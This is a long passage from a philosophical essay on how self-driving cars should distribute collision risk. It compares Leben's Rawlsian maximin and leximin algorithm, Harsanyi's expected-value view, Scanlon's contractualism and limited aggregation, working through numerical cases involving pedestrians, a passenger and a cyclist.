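If the reasons justify a rule, the agreement may be unnecessary. Suppose C rejects a rule that lets cars swerve at lawful cyclists because doing so is wrong. If C already knows that it's wrong, the test adds nothing, and if C doesn't know, the test can't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the objection that contractualism is circular or redundant. The same problem arises if C objects that the rule is unfair, since the judgement of unfairness then seems to justify the rejection on its own.

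Contractualists answer by restricting what counts as an objection. C can't object that the rule permits wrong acts, because the test is supposed to determine which acts are wrong. C can instead cite the chance of dying, the loss of control over what happens to C's body, or how the rule treats C. For example, someone can object that a rule distributing risks by race treats race as a reason for putting people in danger, without first claiming that the rule is wrong overall. Whether the rule is wrong depends on how this objection compares with the objections to the alternatives.

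That answers the charge of circularity, but a more stubborn version of the complaint is that the facts behind C's objection already explain why swerving is wrong. Critics say, for example, that torture is wrong because of the suffering, not because the victim could reject a principle that allows it. Contractualists reply that torture is worse than an equally painful lightning strike because another person inflicts it, and that their theory explains this by asking what people can justify to one another. But the encyclopedia notes that a utilitarian can say torture also involves a gross failure of benevolence, so the example mostly appeals to people who already accept contractualism.

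Contractualists do better when several people's interests conflict. C's danger can't explain on its own why swerving is wrong. C has a 0.45 chance of death in CYCLE LANE, but if braking were certain to kill A and the barrier were certain to kill P, C's objection might no longer be the strongest. The test also limits how objections combine. The risks in BRAKE total 0.81, but no one person faces that much risk, so nobody can object to the total on their own behalf. A and B can each object only to their own risk of 0.40. Someone who just listed the facts of the case would have no reason to leave out the total.

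So the conclusion depends partly on the test but mostly on the limits on objections, and those limits need their own defence. The philosopher Derek Parfit removed two of them. He let people object on behalf of a group and appeal to how good or bad an outcome is apart from its effect on any one person. He argued that, with those changes, contractualism agrees with rule-consequentialism. An engineer who adopted his version could reject BRAKE because of its total risk and would hardly need to talk about agreement.

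Agreement may also help explain why people should care about right and wrong. Suikkanen describes a dilemma named after the philosopher H. A. Prichard. Telling people to do what is right because it is right gives them no further reason, and telling them that it is in their interest gives them the wrong kind of reason. Scanlon answers that acting rightly lets people live with others on terms they can justify to those others. This fits fairly well with what people want to hear after a crash. Nyholm objects to Gogoll and Müller that people will then look for a moral value that directly justifies what the car did, and that telling C's family the rule gave car owners the best chance of survival would be a poor answer. This objection has less force against Scanlon, whose theory doesn't start from self-interest, as Nyholm acknowledges in a note.

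Even so, an engineer can't use Scanlon's test to work out how much stronger C's objection is because C was riding lawfully, or how much weaker A's is because A ignored the signal. Someone has to judge that before comparing the objections, much as a follower of Ross has to weigh one duty against another.

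## The veil of ignorance and the worst-off rule

Leben's algorithm for self-driving cars avoids this weighing. It needs only an estimate of each person's chance of surviving each manoeuvre. For each manoeuvre, the worst-off person is the one least likely to survive, and the algorithm picks the manoeuvre that gives that person the highest chance. It ignores who had the right of way. Leben derives it from Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose rules from behind a veil of ignorance.

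### From cooperation to maximin

Leben argues in four steps:

1. Morality is a solution to problems of cooperation among self-interested organisms, so the best moral theory is the one that solves them most reliably.
2. The fair terms of cooperation are those that self-interested people would choose in an original position.
3. People in that position would use maximin.
4. A car that has to distribute harm should therefore maximise the lowest chance of survival.

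In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is tempted to cheat because their interests differ. Leben reasons that hiding the differences removes the temptation, or in his words, "anonymity produces cooperation". Someone who doesn't know which player they are has a selfish reason to treat both well. His veil hides age, ethnicity, religion, career plans and anything else that distinguishes one person from another, so people behind it know only general facts about human beings. He calls the theory Contractarianism, although people behind his veil lack the bargaining power they keep in Gauthier's version.

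People who don't know their own aims can still care about primary goods, the things anybody needs to pursue any aim. Leben lists life, health, opportunity and essential resources. For collisions he considers only health, and measures it by the probability of survival. A car could estimate that probability from crash records, using the relative speed and angle of the impact, how well each person is protected and, if possible, their age and size.

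In *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, the 2017 paper that introduced the algorithm, Leben simply adopted Rawls's assumption that people in the original position would use maximin. In the book, he defends it by arguing that nobody behind the veil would agree to enslave all Norwegians, because they might turn out to be Norwegian. That is a good reason to be impartial but hardly supports maximin in particular. Someone who wanted the best average prospects would also reject slavery if the slaves lost more than the owners gained.

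A cooperation problem has a solution that leaves everybody better off, but a car that must hit either P or A has no such option. Leben accepts that such dilemmas are not cooperative and extends the rule to them for consistency. However, a rule that is excellent at getting people to cooperate could still be a poor guide to dividing a loss that nobody can avoid.

### How the algorithm chooses

Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) summarises the original version. For each manoeuvre, the car finds the lowest chance of survival that anyone would have, then picks the manoeuvre for which that figure is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, the car sets aside the tied figures and compares the lowest of those that remain. If the manoeuvres are still tied when no figures remain, it chooses at random, a step that Leben added. Rawls had already accepted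 a similar way of breaking ties in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), comparing the second worst-off people when the worst-off do equally well.

In the blog's example, four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. Each person starts with a 0.99 chance of survival. The last column of the table shows the sum of the chances of death.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Lowest chance | Expected deaths |
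|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane and brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | **0.05** | 3.81 |
| Swerve into a wall | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | **1.03** |

The car stays in its lane and hits all four pedestrians. This choice raises the lowest chance of survival by four percentage points but adds nearly three expected deaths.

According to Philosophical Disquisitions, Leben replies that people who had no idea which of the five they would be might well prefer maximin, and that any moral rule gives counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. The second reply is true but doesn't help much, because some rules give worse results than others, and maximin gives this one in an ordinary case with plausible numbers. Leben's defence therefore depends on whether people behind the veil would choose maximin.

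### Ties and the move to leximin

Leben's book changes how the algorithm deals with ties. Suppose that four people face these chances of death:

| | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Option 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The highest risk is 0.50 under both options. Leben originally favoured a rule called Maximin+, which treats tied values as one and masks them all. That leaves two risks of zero under option 1 and a highest risk of 0.10 under option 2, so the car chooses option 1. Leximin masks only one 0.50 under each option. The next-highest risk is then 0.50 under option 1 and 0.10 under option 2, so the car chooses option 2. This seems clearly better, since it leaves one person in grave danger instead of two.

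Leben changed his mind because Maximin+ can fail to select an improvement that makes nobody worse off. If higher numbers are better, then (1, 2, 2) is better than (1, 1, 2) for the second person and worse for no one. But Maximin+ masks every 1, then every 2, which leaves nothing to compare, so it chooses at random. Leximin always selects the better option in such cases. It lists each option's values from lowest to highest and compares them in order. If one option is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody, it will have the higher value at the first place where the lists differ.

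The change also affects the standard trolley case, where either one person or five will certainly die. Maximin+ masks all the deaths and chooses at random. Leximin cancels one death on each side, which leaves four deaths on one side, so it saves the five. Keeling had noted that leximin with complete information saves the greater number in such cases, whereas Leben was then recommending a random choice.

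Leben's theory now considers the number of people at risk, but only when the people being compared face exactly the same risk. Planners that work with probabilities will almost never find an exact tie, so this concession makes almost no difference to how a car behaves. If one person would face a 0.501 chance of death and five others would face 0.500 each, leximin protects the one.

In the running case, the highest individual risk is different under each manoeuvre, so leximin has no tie to break and selects BRAKE, as maximin does.

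The book also compares what people lose rather than what they end up with. This makes little difference if the car counts only survival, because nearly everyone on the road starts with the same high chance of surviving the next ten seconds. It would matter a great deal if the car also counted years of life, an idea Leben considers in a note. In his example, one person has a 0.5 chance of survival and 30 good years left, and the other has a 0.8 chance and 5 years left. Their expected years are 15 and 4, so a car that compared what people end up with would favour the second person, who is older. But the first person loses 15 expected years and the second loses only one, so a car that compared losses would favour the first. Leben thinks that people behind the veil would favour whoever had more years to live, which fits the comparison of losses, but he is wary of letting a car rank lives this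 way and prefers to use survival probabilities alone.

### Whether people behind the veil would gamble

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, accepted the original position but rejected maximin, the rule of judging options by their worst outcomes. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that required flying out the next day. Because the plane might crash and kill them, a person following maximin would have to take the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. They could also never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

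Harsanyi instead proposes maximising expected value, with each person behind the veil assuming an equal chance of being anyone. In the example with four pedestrians, each person would have a 0.762 chance of dying if the car stayed in its lane and a 0.206 chance if it swerved, so a selfish person would surely want it to swerve.

Leben agrees that self-interested people should maximise expected value. He illustrates where he differs from Harsanyi with a choice between giving six people 10 units each and giving one of them 120 and the rest nothing. The expected values are 10 and 20, so someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would take the gamble. But Leben's veil is thicker than Harsanyi's because it hides how many people are in each position. People behind it know that the gamble leaves somebody with nothing, but not whether this happens to five people or five million. They can't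 calculate an expected value without those numbers, so he thinks they should make the worst position as good as possible.

This reply works only if there is a good reason to hide the numbers. Leben's reason is that people who know one person in fifty is paralysed can discount paralysis as a 2 per cent risk, and their interests will then differ from those of the person who is paralysed. But they would still be impartial, since none of them would know who that person was. In the crash example, someone could know there were four pedestrians and one passenger without knowing which of the five they would be.

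The philosopher Lara Buchak gives a similar defence of letting people behind the veil know the numbers. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disagrees, but for reasons that apply mainly to Rawls's own subject, the basic institutions of a society. Those choosing the institutions would have to know how many people each possible set of principles would put in each social class, and Weithman doubts that anyone could know this. A car's planner doesn't face this difficulty, because it must count the people in front of the car before it can choose an action. Weithman also allows that Buchak's approach may suit other questions about distribution.

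Buchak's own rule falls between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Everybody counts, but people count more the worse off they are compared with the others. The exact weights depend on how cautious it is reasonable to be. One of her examples of a cautious attitude is to square the probability of doing at least as well as a given level. With four people, this gives the worst-off person a weight of 7/16 and the others 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. In the running case, the weighted risk is about 0.302 for BRAKE, 0.219 for BARRIER and 0.223 for CYCLE LANE. BRAKE comes last even though the worst-off person counts seven times as much as the best-off. If the other three people had equal weights, the worst-off person would have to count nearly six times as much as each of them before the car braked.

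These figures suggest that people behind the veil could be very cautious and still reject maximin. Maximin is the limiting case of caution, in which only the worst-off person counts unless there is a tie.

Leben also defends maximin without relying on what people would choose, by comparing how well different rules produce cooperation. Suppose that two players get 3 each if they cooperate, but if one exploits the other, the exploiter gets 10 and the other gets 0. A rule that maximises the total recommends exploitation, and maximin recommends cooperation. This is a fair objection to a rule based only on totals, but it doesn't single out maximin. A rule that gave the worse-off player's payoff three times as much weight would also recommend cooperation, by 12 to 10.

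Harsanyi's paper also gives counterexamples to the absolute priority that maximin gives the worst-off. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer. Harsanyi says Rawls's principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because that patient is less fortunate. Leben's comparison of losses could avoid this result, because the healthy patient has many more years to lose. It would not help in the case of the four pedestrians, who would each lose almost as much as the passenger.

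Rawls thought that overriding the worst-off person's interests for the sake of a greater total treated that person merely as a means. Harsanyi answered that "merely as a means" naturally refers to using someone's body or abilities, not to giving a scarce resource to someone who needs it more. If it did cover such cases, it would also condemn sacrificing one person's vital need to another's trivial one. Steering into the barrier doesn't use P's body to save A and B, who would be just as safe if the passenger seat were empty. P can still object to being put in danger, but A and B could make the same objection if the car braked instead.

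### What Rawls used maximin for

Rawls did not think that people should generally judge options by their worst outcomes. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson, 2018) distinguishes two rules that are both called maximin. The first, which Rawls called the difference principle, is a principle of justice that says social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off. The second is a rule for individual choice that says people should pick the option with the best worst outcome. Rawls defended the first but rejected the second for choices under risk, where people have an objective basis for estimating probabilities. He also did not accept the second as a general rule for choices under uncertainty, where people have no such basis.

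In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described conditions that make it sensible to concentrate on the worst outcome. People know little or nothing about the probabilities, they care very little about getting more than the minimum they can guarantee, and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. These conditions may hold when people are choosing between a society that guarantees equal liberty and one that might enslave them, but they don't hold in the crash with four pedestrians. Maximin guarantees a 0.05 chance of survival, which nobody would regard as enough, and people care enormously about having 0.99 instead. The option maximin selects is also intolerable for four of the five people.

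Leben could answer that the planner's estimates concern what will happen in the crash, whereas people behind the veil are uncertain about who they will be. Gustafsson confirms that this was the uncertainty Rawls had in mind. Rawls thought that having no reason to expect to be one person rather than another did not justify assigning an equal chance to each. But safety regulators know how often crashes involve pedestrians, cyclists and passengers, and how many of each. If people behind the veil could use those facts, as Gustafsson thinks they could use other facts about a society's risks, they would have some idea how often a rule like Leben's would kill people.

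Gustafsson argues that people behind the veil would reject the difference principle even if they knew nothing about their chances of being any particular person. Suppose option A has an equal chance of giving Alice 5 and Bob 1 or Alice 1 and Bob 5, while option B gives each of them 2 for certain. Under a principle that ranks options by how the worst-off person ends up, B is better, because somebody always ends up with 1 under A. Yet Alice and Bob can each expect 3 from A and only 2 from B. People behind the veil can see that A offers everyone better prospects, so they can choose it without knowing who they will be.

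A car could make the same mistake. Suppose a skid is equally likely to hit either of two people, and the car's planner finds the worst-off person in each possible skid separately. It might then choose a manoeuvre that puts both people in greater danger. Leben's algorithm avoids this if it first combines all the possible skids into one chance of survival for each person. He writes that a car should consider both the likelihood and the severity of a collision, but he does not specify how to combine them.

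In his later writings, Rawls defends the difference principle differently, by appealing to reciprocity, the idea that people who do well from social cooperation should do so on terms that also benefit those who do less well. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, argues that this reasoning, once corrected, supports a principle of "restricted utility" instead. Even if reciprocity did support the difference principle, it would be hard to apply to the four pedestrians. They have not shared in any benefit that the passenger could now be asked to repay, and the passenger is the one whom Leben's rule protects.

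### Keeling's critique

Keeling also rejects Leben's algorithm, partly because Leben's parties face a different choice from the one Rawls had in mind. Survival is a primary good, since people need to be alive to pursue anything else, but Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is one. A person can have and use an income or a legal right, whereas a 0.05 chance of living is a gamble on something valuable. If Keeling is right, Leben's parties are choosing between gambles rather than deciding how a society should distribute goods, as Rawls's parties do. It then seems natural to judge their choice by the usual standards for rational gambling, which Rawls did not want to replace with maximin.

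One of those standards is the Archimedean property, which Keeling uses in his argument. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the property requires that there be some probability ε above zero for which they would rather have A with probability 1 − ε and C with probability ε than have B for certain. In other words, they would risk the worst outcome to get the best one if the chance of the worst were small enough.

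An extreme example shows how maximin conflicts with this. Suppose a rule can either give each of a million people a 0.51 chance of death, or give one of them a 0.52 chance and guarantee that all the others survive. Maximin selects the first option because nobody then faces a risk above 0.51. On average, about 510,000 people would die under that option, compared with about half a person under the second. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the million would accept a one-in-a-million chance of facing the 0.52 risk to avoid the certainty of facing the 0.51 risk.

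Leben can again reply that people behind his veil don't know that there are a million people, or that only one of them would get C. That prevents them from doing the calculation, but it also makes the thick veil look like a bad idea. If a slightly higher risk for one person can justify half a million deaths only when people behind the veil don't know how many will die, the obvious remedy is to give them that information.

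Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the whole disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls to the continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. People sometimes have reason to deny this. For example, someone might refuse any chance of slavery, however small, in exchange for a higher income, because they regard freedom as more important than any amount of money. But unlike freedom and slavery, a 0.51 and a 0.52 chance of death differ only in degree, and people routinely accept much smaller increases in their chance of death to get home sooner.

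Leben doesn't criticise people for taking such risks. He mentions that only 210 of the three billion people who flew commercially in 2013 died, and says most people willingly accept a risk that small. In his theory, a person's consent overrides the default assumption that health matters more than convenience. Otherwise, he notes, a robot shop assistant would refuse to sell anyone cigarettes. But a car has no time to ask for consent in an emergency, and a passenger's consent could not cover the risk to a cyclist. His theory therefore allows people to risk their own lives but gives the planner no way to tell which risks they would accept when their lives are at stake together.

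### Small differences and better protection

Philosophical Disquisitions points out that swapping two small survival probabilities reverses the car's decision in the case of the four pedestrians. If the pedestrians had a 0.01 chance of surviving a collision and the passenger had a 0.05 chance of surviving the wall, the car would swerve. The number of people at risk would be the same, and swerving would save far more lives in both cases.

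The running case is just as sensitive. If the barrier gave P a 0.41 chance of death instead of 0.50, the car would brake, with 0.81 expected deaths. At 0.39, it would steer into the barrier, with 0.39 expected deaths. A planner is unlikely to estimate a person's chance of surviving a crash to within two percentage points, so under maximin a small error can double the expected deaths. A rule that minimises total risk also has points where its decision changes, but the two options have the same total risk there, so a small error adds very little to the expected deaths.

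The sensitivity also produces a strange incentive. Suppose a manufacturer fits better airbags, which lower P's risk of death at the barrier from 0.50 to 0.39. The car now steers into the barrier instead of braking, so the airbags raise P's chance of death in this emergency from 0.01 to 0.39. A car that minimised total risk would have steered into the barrier even without the better airbags, so fitting them would have reduced P's risk.

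Motorcyclists have the same problem. Jesse Kirkpatrick objected in *Slate* that cars would be programmed to hit riders who wear helmets, because they are more likely to survive. Helmets reduce deaths by 22 to 42 per cent, according to a government report he cited, so the law should not discourage them. Minimising total risk gives the same result as maximin when the choice is between one rider with a helmet and one without. But under maximin, the car would also hit two riders with helmets, who would each face a 0.30 chance of death, rather than one without, who would face a 0.40 chance.

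Leben thinks the practical worry is silly, because riders are far more likely to have an ordinary crash, in which a helmet helps, than to be one of two possible victims in a dilemma. He is surely right about helmets and airbags. However, he also argues that the choice of moral rule matters because slight differences in how cars steer will add up over trillions of interactions. If cars routinely gave a little less room to riders with helmets, those riders would face slightly more risk on every trip, though probably not enough to make wearing a helmet a bad idea.

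Leben responds to the complaint that this is unfair by arguing that the car isn't targeting or punishing anybody, only making the lowest chance of survival as high as possible. He adds that its decisions are fair by definition if people in the original position would choose leximin. His point about intentions is reasonable, but his point about fairness assumes that they would choose leximin, and the helmeted rider's complaint is a reason to doubt it. People behind the veil would know that they might be someone who takes precautions, and they might want a rule that did not put them at a disadvantage for doing so.

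### Maximin in ordinary driving

In ordinary driving, a car that always maximised the lowest chance of survival would hardly move, because any trip puts somebody at slightly greater risk. Leben deals with this by treating the road as a landscape. The destination is a hollow that draws the car in, and each possible collision is a hill that pushes it away. The height of a hill is the chance of death for the person worst off in that collision. The car follows the slope downwards, so it keeps further from a cyclist than from a well-protected van.

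Adding hollows and hills together trades progress against risk, much like the weighted sums that other planners use. Leben acknowledges that a strong enough pull towards the destination could overcome the push away from harm. He accepts the parallel conclusion about people, that acting immorally can in rare cases be in someone's interest. An engineer therefore still has to decide how deep to make the hollow for a car, and the original position provides no figure for that.

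Leben suggests testing rival rules in simulations with millions of interactions. He predicts that adding up everyone's risks would lead to fewer collisions, and that his own rule, maximin, might lead to fewer deaths. The second prediction is doubtful because, when the figures are probabilities of death, the option with the lowest total has the fewest expected deaths, so maximin cannot do better in any single choice. It might still do better over a whole journey if it kept cars out of dangerous situations in the first place. Geisslinger's worst-off term did badly in simulation, but this did not test Leben's rule because the term ignored probability.

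A rule can also fail the worst-off by protecting them in each decision separately. *Towards Just AI Systems*, an online essay about fairness in algorithms, gives an example with two students and two decisions. One decision gives them 2 and 5 units, and the other gives them 6 and 2, for totals of 8 and 7. A pair of decisions that each satisfied maximin would have left the worse-off student with only 4. Road users are in a similar position because most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians. A rule that protected whoever was worst off in each emergency could leave all of them with a higher chance of dying on the road over their lives.

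### Asking people to choose behind a veil

In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first reasoned from behind a veil of ignorance, considering what they would want if they had an equal chance of being each person affected by a dilemma. They then gave an ordinary moral judgement about the same dilemma, or chose a policy or a charity. Others skipped the veil exercise. The exercise made people more likely to choose the option that did the most good overall in the footbridge case, a medical case and a real decision about a donation.

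In one of the experiments, participants considered a self-driving car that could either kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger, and then said what policy they would support. Those who had first imagined having an equal chance of being anyone involved were more willing to require cars to save the greater number. The researchers found that neither simple probabilistic reasoning nor taking another person's perspective explained the effect of the veil exercise.

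These results suggest that imagining a veil doesn't naturally lead people to think only of the worst-off. But the experiments used Harsanyi's veil, under which participants knew how many people were involved and had an equal chance of being each of them. The car dilemma also can't distinguish leximin from minimising total harm. Somebody was certain to die whatever the car did, so leximin would cancel one death on each side and also favour saving the greater number. Of Leben's two rules, only the older one conflicts with what participants preferred, because it would have required a coin toss. A better test would use unequal risks, such as the 0.01 and 0.05 chances of survival in the kind of example Leben originally used.

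Laura Weidinger and colleagues got a different result in 2023, when they asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group in a harvesting game. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group tended to prefer that the assistant help the worst-off member. But they were only deciding who got help in a game, and didn't have to accept several likely deaths to make one person slightly safer.

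## Rules no one could reasonably reject

Anyone who uses a veil of ignorance must decide how much the people behind it know, and that decision largely determines which rule those people choose. Scanlon avoids this problem because the people in his theory know who they are. They also want to be able to justify themselves to one another, so a reasonable person drops an objection on learning that someone else has a stronger one.

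In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. As Suikkanen describes the test, one first lists the principles that could govern a given kind of situation, such as an emergency at a crossing, and works out how each person's life would go if everybody followed each one. Whatever makes a person's life worse under a principle gives that person an objection to it. One then finds the strongest objection that any single person has to each principle. No one could reasonably reject the principle whose strongest objection is weakest, because somebody has a stronger objection to every alternative.

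Since the comparison covers whole lives, small burdens can add up if they fall on the same person. The car that can pass cyclist C at once has two chances in a million of a collision if it does so, and one in ten million if it waits eight seconds. If such cars came up behind C ten times a day, 250 days a year, for forty years, C would have about an 18 per cent chance of a collision if they passed at once and about a 1 per cent chance if they waited. A passenger held up just as often would lose a little over nine days. Although no single pass matters much to anybody, C's objection to passing at once is much stronger than the passenger's objection to waiting.

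In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) list three conditions that an objection must meet to count. It must be personal, meaning that it concerns the interests of someone the principle affects. A can't object to BRAKE on the grounds that two deaths make the world worse. It must be individual, so A can object to A's own 0.40 chance of death but can't add B's chance to it. It must also be generic, meaning that anyone in the same position could make it. P can object to the danger of the barrier, as any passenger could, but not on the basis of P's unusual fear of concrete.

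### Complaints in the running case

To apply the test, an engineer needs a way to measure complaints. A simple one is to take a person's risk under an option and subtract the lowest risk that person would face under the other options. If the result is negative, the person has no complaint.

| Trajectory | P | A | B | C | Largest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | **0.40** |
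| BARRIER | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| CYCLE LANE | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

No one could reasonably reject BRAKE. A and B have a serious objection to it, but P's objection to the barrier and C's objection to the swerve are both stronger.

Maximin also selects BRAKE, but the two rules can disagree because maximin ignores how much difference the car's choice makes to each person. Suppose one person has a 0.60 chance of death if the car stays in its lane and a 0.59 chance if it swerves, while swerving would raise a second person's chance from 0 to 0.50. Maximin makes the car swerve, because that lowers the highest individual risk from 0.60 to 0.59. The complaint measure keeps the car in its lane, which seems right, because the first person's complaint against staying is only 0.01 and the second person's complaint against swerving is 0.50.

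The measure is cruder than Scanlon's theory. Scanlon denies that all objections can be weighed in terms of well-being, and he counts other burdens, such as losing control over what happens to one's body. The measure also treats a chance of death as a burden in itself, which assumes that people should judge a rule by their prospects rather than by what actually happens to them.

### Twenty pedestrians

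If twenty pedestrians, each facing the same risks as A, replaced A and B, the largest complaints would still be 0.40, 0.49 and 0.45, so the car would still brake. Braking would result in 8.01 expected deaths, compared with 0.50 if the car steered into the barrier. The eighteen extra pedestrians don't change the decision, because each can complain only of their own 0.40 risk.

Scanlon had a good reason for refusing to add complaints together. In one of his examples, equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The station can free him only by interrupting the World Cup final for fifteen minutes. Most people think it should, however many millions are watching. Someone who added up the viewers' disappointment would have to leave Jones there if the audience was large enough. On Scanlon's test, no viewer's objection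 comes close to Jones's.

But the same refusal creates a problem when lives are at stake on both sides. In 1977, the philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can save either one stranger or several others should toss a coin. According to *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka, 2000), Taurek thought this treated everyone with equal concern because it gave each person an equal chance of survival. Scanlon's test seems to support Taurek. If the rescuer tosses a coin, the strongest objection anyone has is to a one-in-two chance of death, whereas under a rule of saving the larger group, the one person can object to certain death.

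Lotteries can do well on the test even when no complaints are tied. If the car in the running case braked with a probability of 0.345, steered into the barrier with a probability of 0.31 and swerved into the cycle lane otherwise, everybody's complaint would be about 0.155, far below the 0.40 against BRAKE. But the car would swerve towards C about a third of the time, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.63, which is higher than if it always chose the barrier. People who dislike this result could insist on comparing complaints after the draw. If the draw selects the swerve, C then faces a 0.45 chance of death, and having held a lottery does not reduce it.

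### Scanlon's tie-breaking argument

Scanlon tried to show, without adding anyone's claims together, that a rescuer must save the larger group. Suppose a car is certain to kill either one person or two others. If only one of the two were there, that person's claim would balance the claim of the person on the other side, and a coin toss would be fair. If the engineer still tosses a coin when the second person is there too, the second person can complain that their life made no difference to the decision, because the car does exactly what it would have done in their absence. Scanlon argues that the only way to give that person's life the same importance as everyone else's is to let it break the tie.

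Otsuka objects that this brings in the combined claim of a group after all. Taken alone, the second person's claim is exactly as strong as that of the one person on the other side, so it tips the balance only because the first person's claim is already on the same side as the second's.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, raises two further problems. If the second person can demand only that their presence make some difference, a weighted lottery would satisfy them. The car could give the two a two-thirds chance of being spared and the one a one-third chance, so each person's presence would affect the odds. The argument also can't explain why the case for saving the larger group seems to get stronger as the group grows, because each member has the same complaint against being ignored whether the group has two members or a billion.

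The tie-breaking argument doesn't help the twenty pedestrians in any case, because their complaint is 0.40 and P's is 0.49. Leben's leximin had the same limitation, which is serious for a planner that works with probabilities. Scanlon later wrote that the part of his book on aggregation seemed to him the least satisfactory.

### Comparisons that go in a circle

One-against-one comparison may have a deeper fault. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines a doctor with three pills and four patients whose limbs are all paralysed. Any of the first three would recover the use of both arms with one pill, and more pills would not help further. The fourth would recover one arm with the first pill, the other arm with the second and a leg with the third.

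Suppose the doctor starts by giving all three pills to the fourth patient. If the doctor moved one pill to another patient, the fourth patient would lose one limb and the other would keep two, so a doctor who compares people one against one should move it. The same reasoning applies to the second and third pills, until each of the first three patients has one. But the fourth patient has now lost three limbs, and can object that nobody else would lose more than two if the doctor gave all the pills back. Giving them back returns the doctor to the starting point, so no choice is stable. Otsuka thinks this threatens Scanlon's view as well as Taurek's, since Scanlon also compares people in pairs.

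The complaint measure avoids the circle by comparing what each person gets under an option with the best they could get under any option. If the first three patients each get a pill, the fourth has a complaint of three limbs. Under every other distribution, the largest complaint is two limbs. Counting how many people have that complaint, and then comparing smaller complaints, favours giving pills to two of the first three patients and one to the fourth. However, if the doctor could choose only between this distribution and giving the first three patients a pill each, the doctor would have to do the latter. The choice between these two distributions therefore depends on whether the doctor could also have given all three pills to the fourth patient, even though the measure would reject that option. A planner that samples hundreds of trajectories could have the same problem, and a slightly different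 sample might change which of two good trajectories it follows.

In the running case, comparing the trajectories two at a time produces no circle. It gives the same ranking as the table, with BRAKE first, CYCLE LANE second and BARRIER last.

### Counting only the claims that are strong enough

Scanlon suggested one way to let numbers matter in some cases without letting the television viewers' interests outweigh Jones's. A smaller harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. Losing a limb may be relevant to losing a life, so enough lost limbs could outweigh a death, but no number of headaches could, because a headache isn't relevant to a death.

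Philosophers now call views of this kind limited aggregation. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) developed the best-known version to explain why many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would not let anyone die to spare a great many people a very minor harm. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, states the principle as follows. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it. The rescuer should then satisfy the greatest sum of relevant claims.

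This gives a sensible answer when the only options are BRAKE and BARRIER. The twenty pedestrians have claims of 0.40 each, which are clearly relevant to P's claim of 0.49. Their claims add up to 8, so the car steers into the barrier. It would still do so with only A and B on the road, because their claims total 0.80.

Including CYCLE LANE makes C's safety depend on how strong a claim must be to count as relevant. Suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least a fifth as strong as its strongest competitor. In the original case, CYCLE LANE beats BRAKE, because A and B each gain 0.35 from it and C loses only 0.45. Between CYCLE LANE and BARRIER, P's claim against BARRIER is 0.48 and C's claim against CYCLE LANE is 0.45. A and B also have claims of 0.05 each against CYCLE LANE, but these are too weak to count, so the car swerves towards C. If the threshold were a twentieth, A's and B's claims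 would count, the total against CYCLE LANE would be 0.55, and the car would steer into the barrier, even though C's own claim would be unchanged.

With twenty pedestrians and a threshold of a fifth, the car would still choose CYCLE LANE. This would expose each pedestrian to a 0.05 chance of death, or one expected death in total, but the calculation would leave out all these risks. A small chance of death is not a small harm in the way that a headache is. Someone who judged claims by what might happen to people would count all twenty pedestrians' claims as relevant.

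A high threshold also gives the wrong answer when everyone faces equally serious harm. Derek Parfit describes a case in which many people each face 100 days of pain, and a doctor can either spare one of them all 100 days or spare everyone ten. Parfit thinks it clear that the doctor should help everyone if there are enough of them. A self-driving car might face a similar choice between lowering one person's chance of death from 0.50 to 0 and lowering a thousand other people's chances from 0.50 to 0.45. The second option would save fifty lives on average, but a threshold of a fifth would rule it out.

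Critics of limited aggregation can therefore ask for an account of relevance that does more than match a few intuitions, and Zhang agrees that Scanlon never gave one. Zhang also has to show that a contractualist is entitled to count numbers at all. He does this by separating how people justify a rule to one another from what the rule requires an agent to do. He allows only the reasons of single individuals in the justification, but a rule may require an agent to count people if each individual has a strong enough personal reason to want such a rule. Zhang thinks that individuals do have such a reason, based on the ideal of equal consideration.

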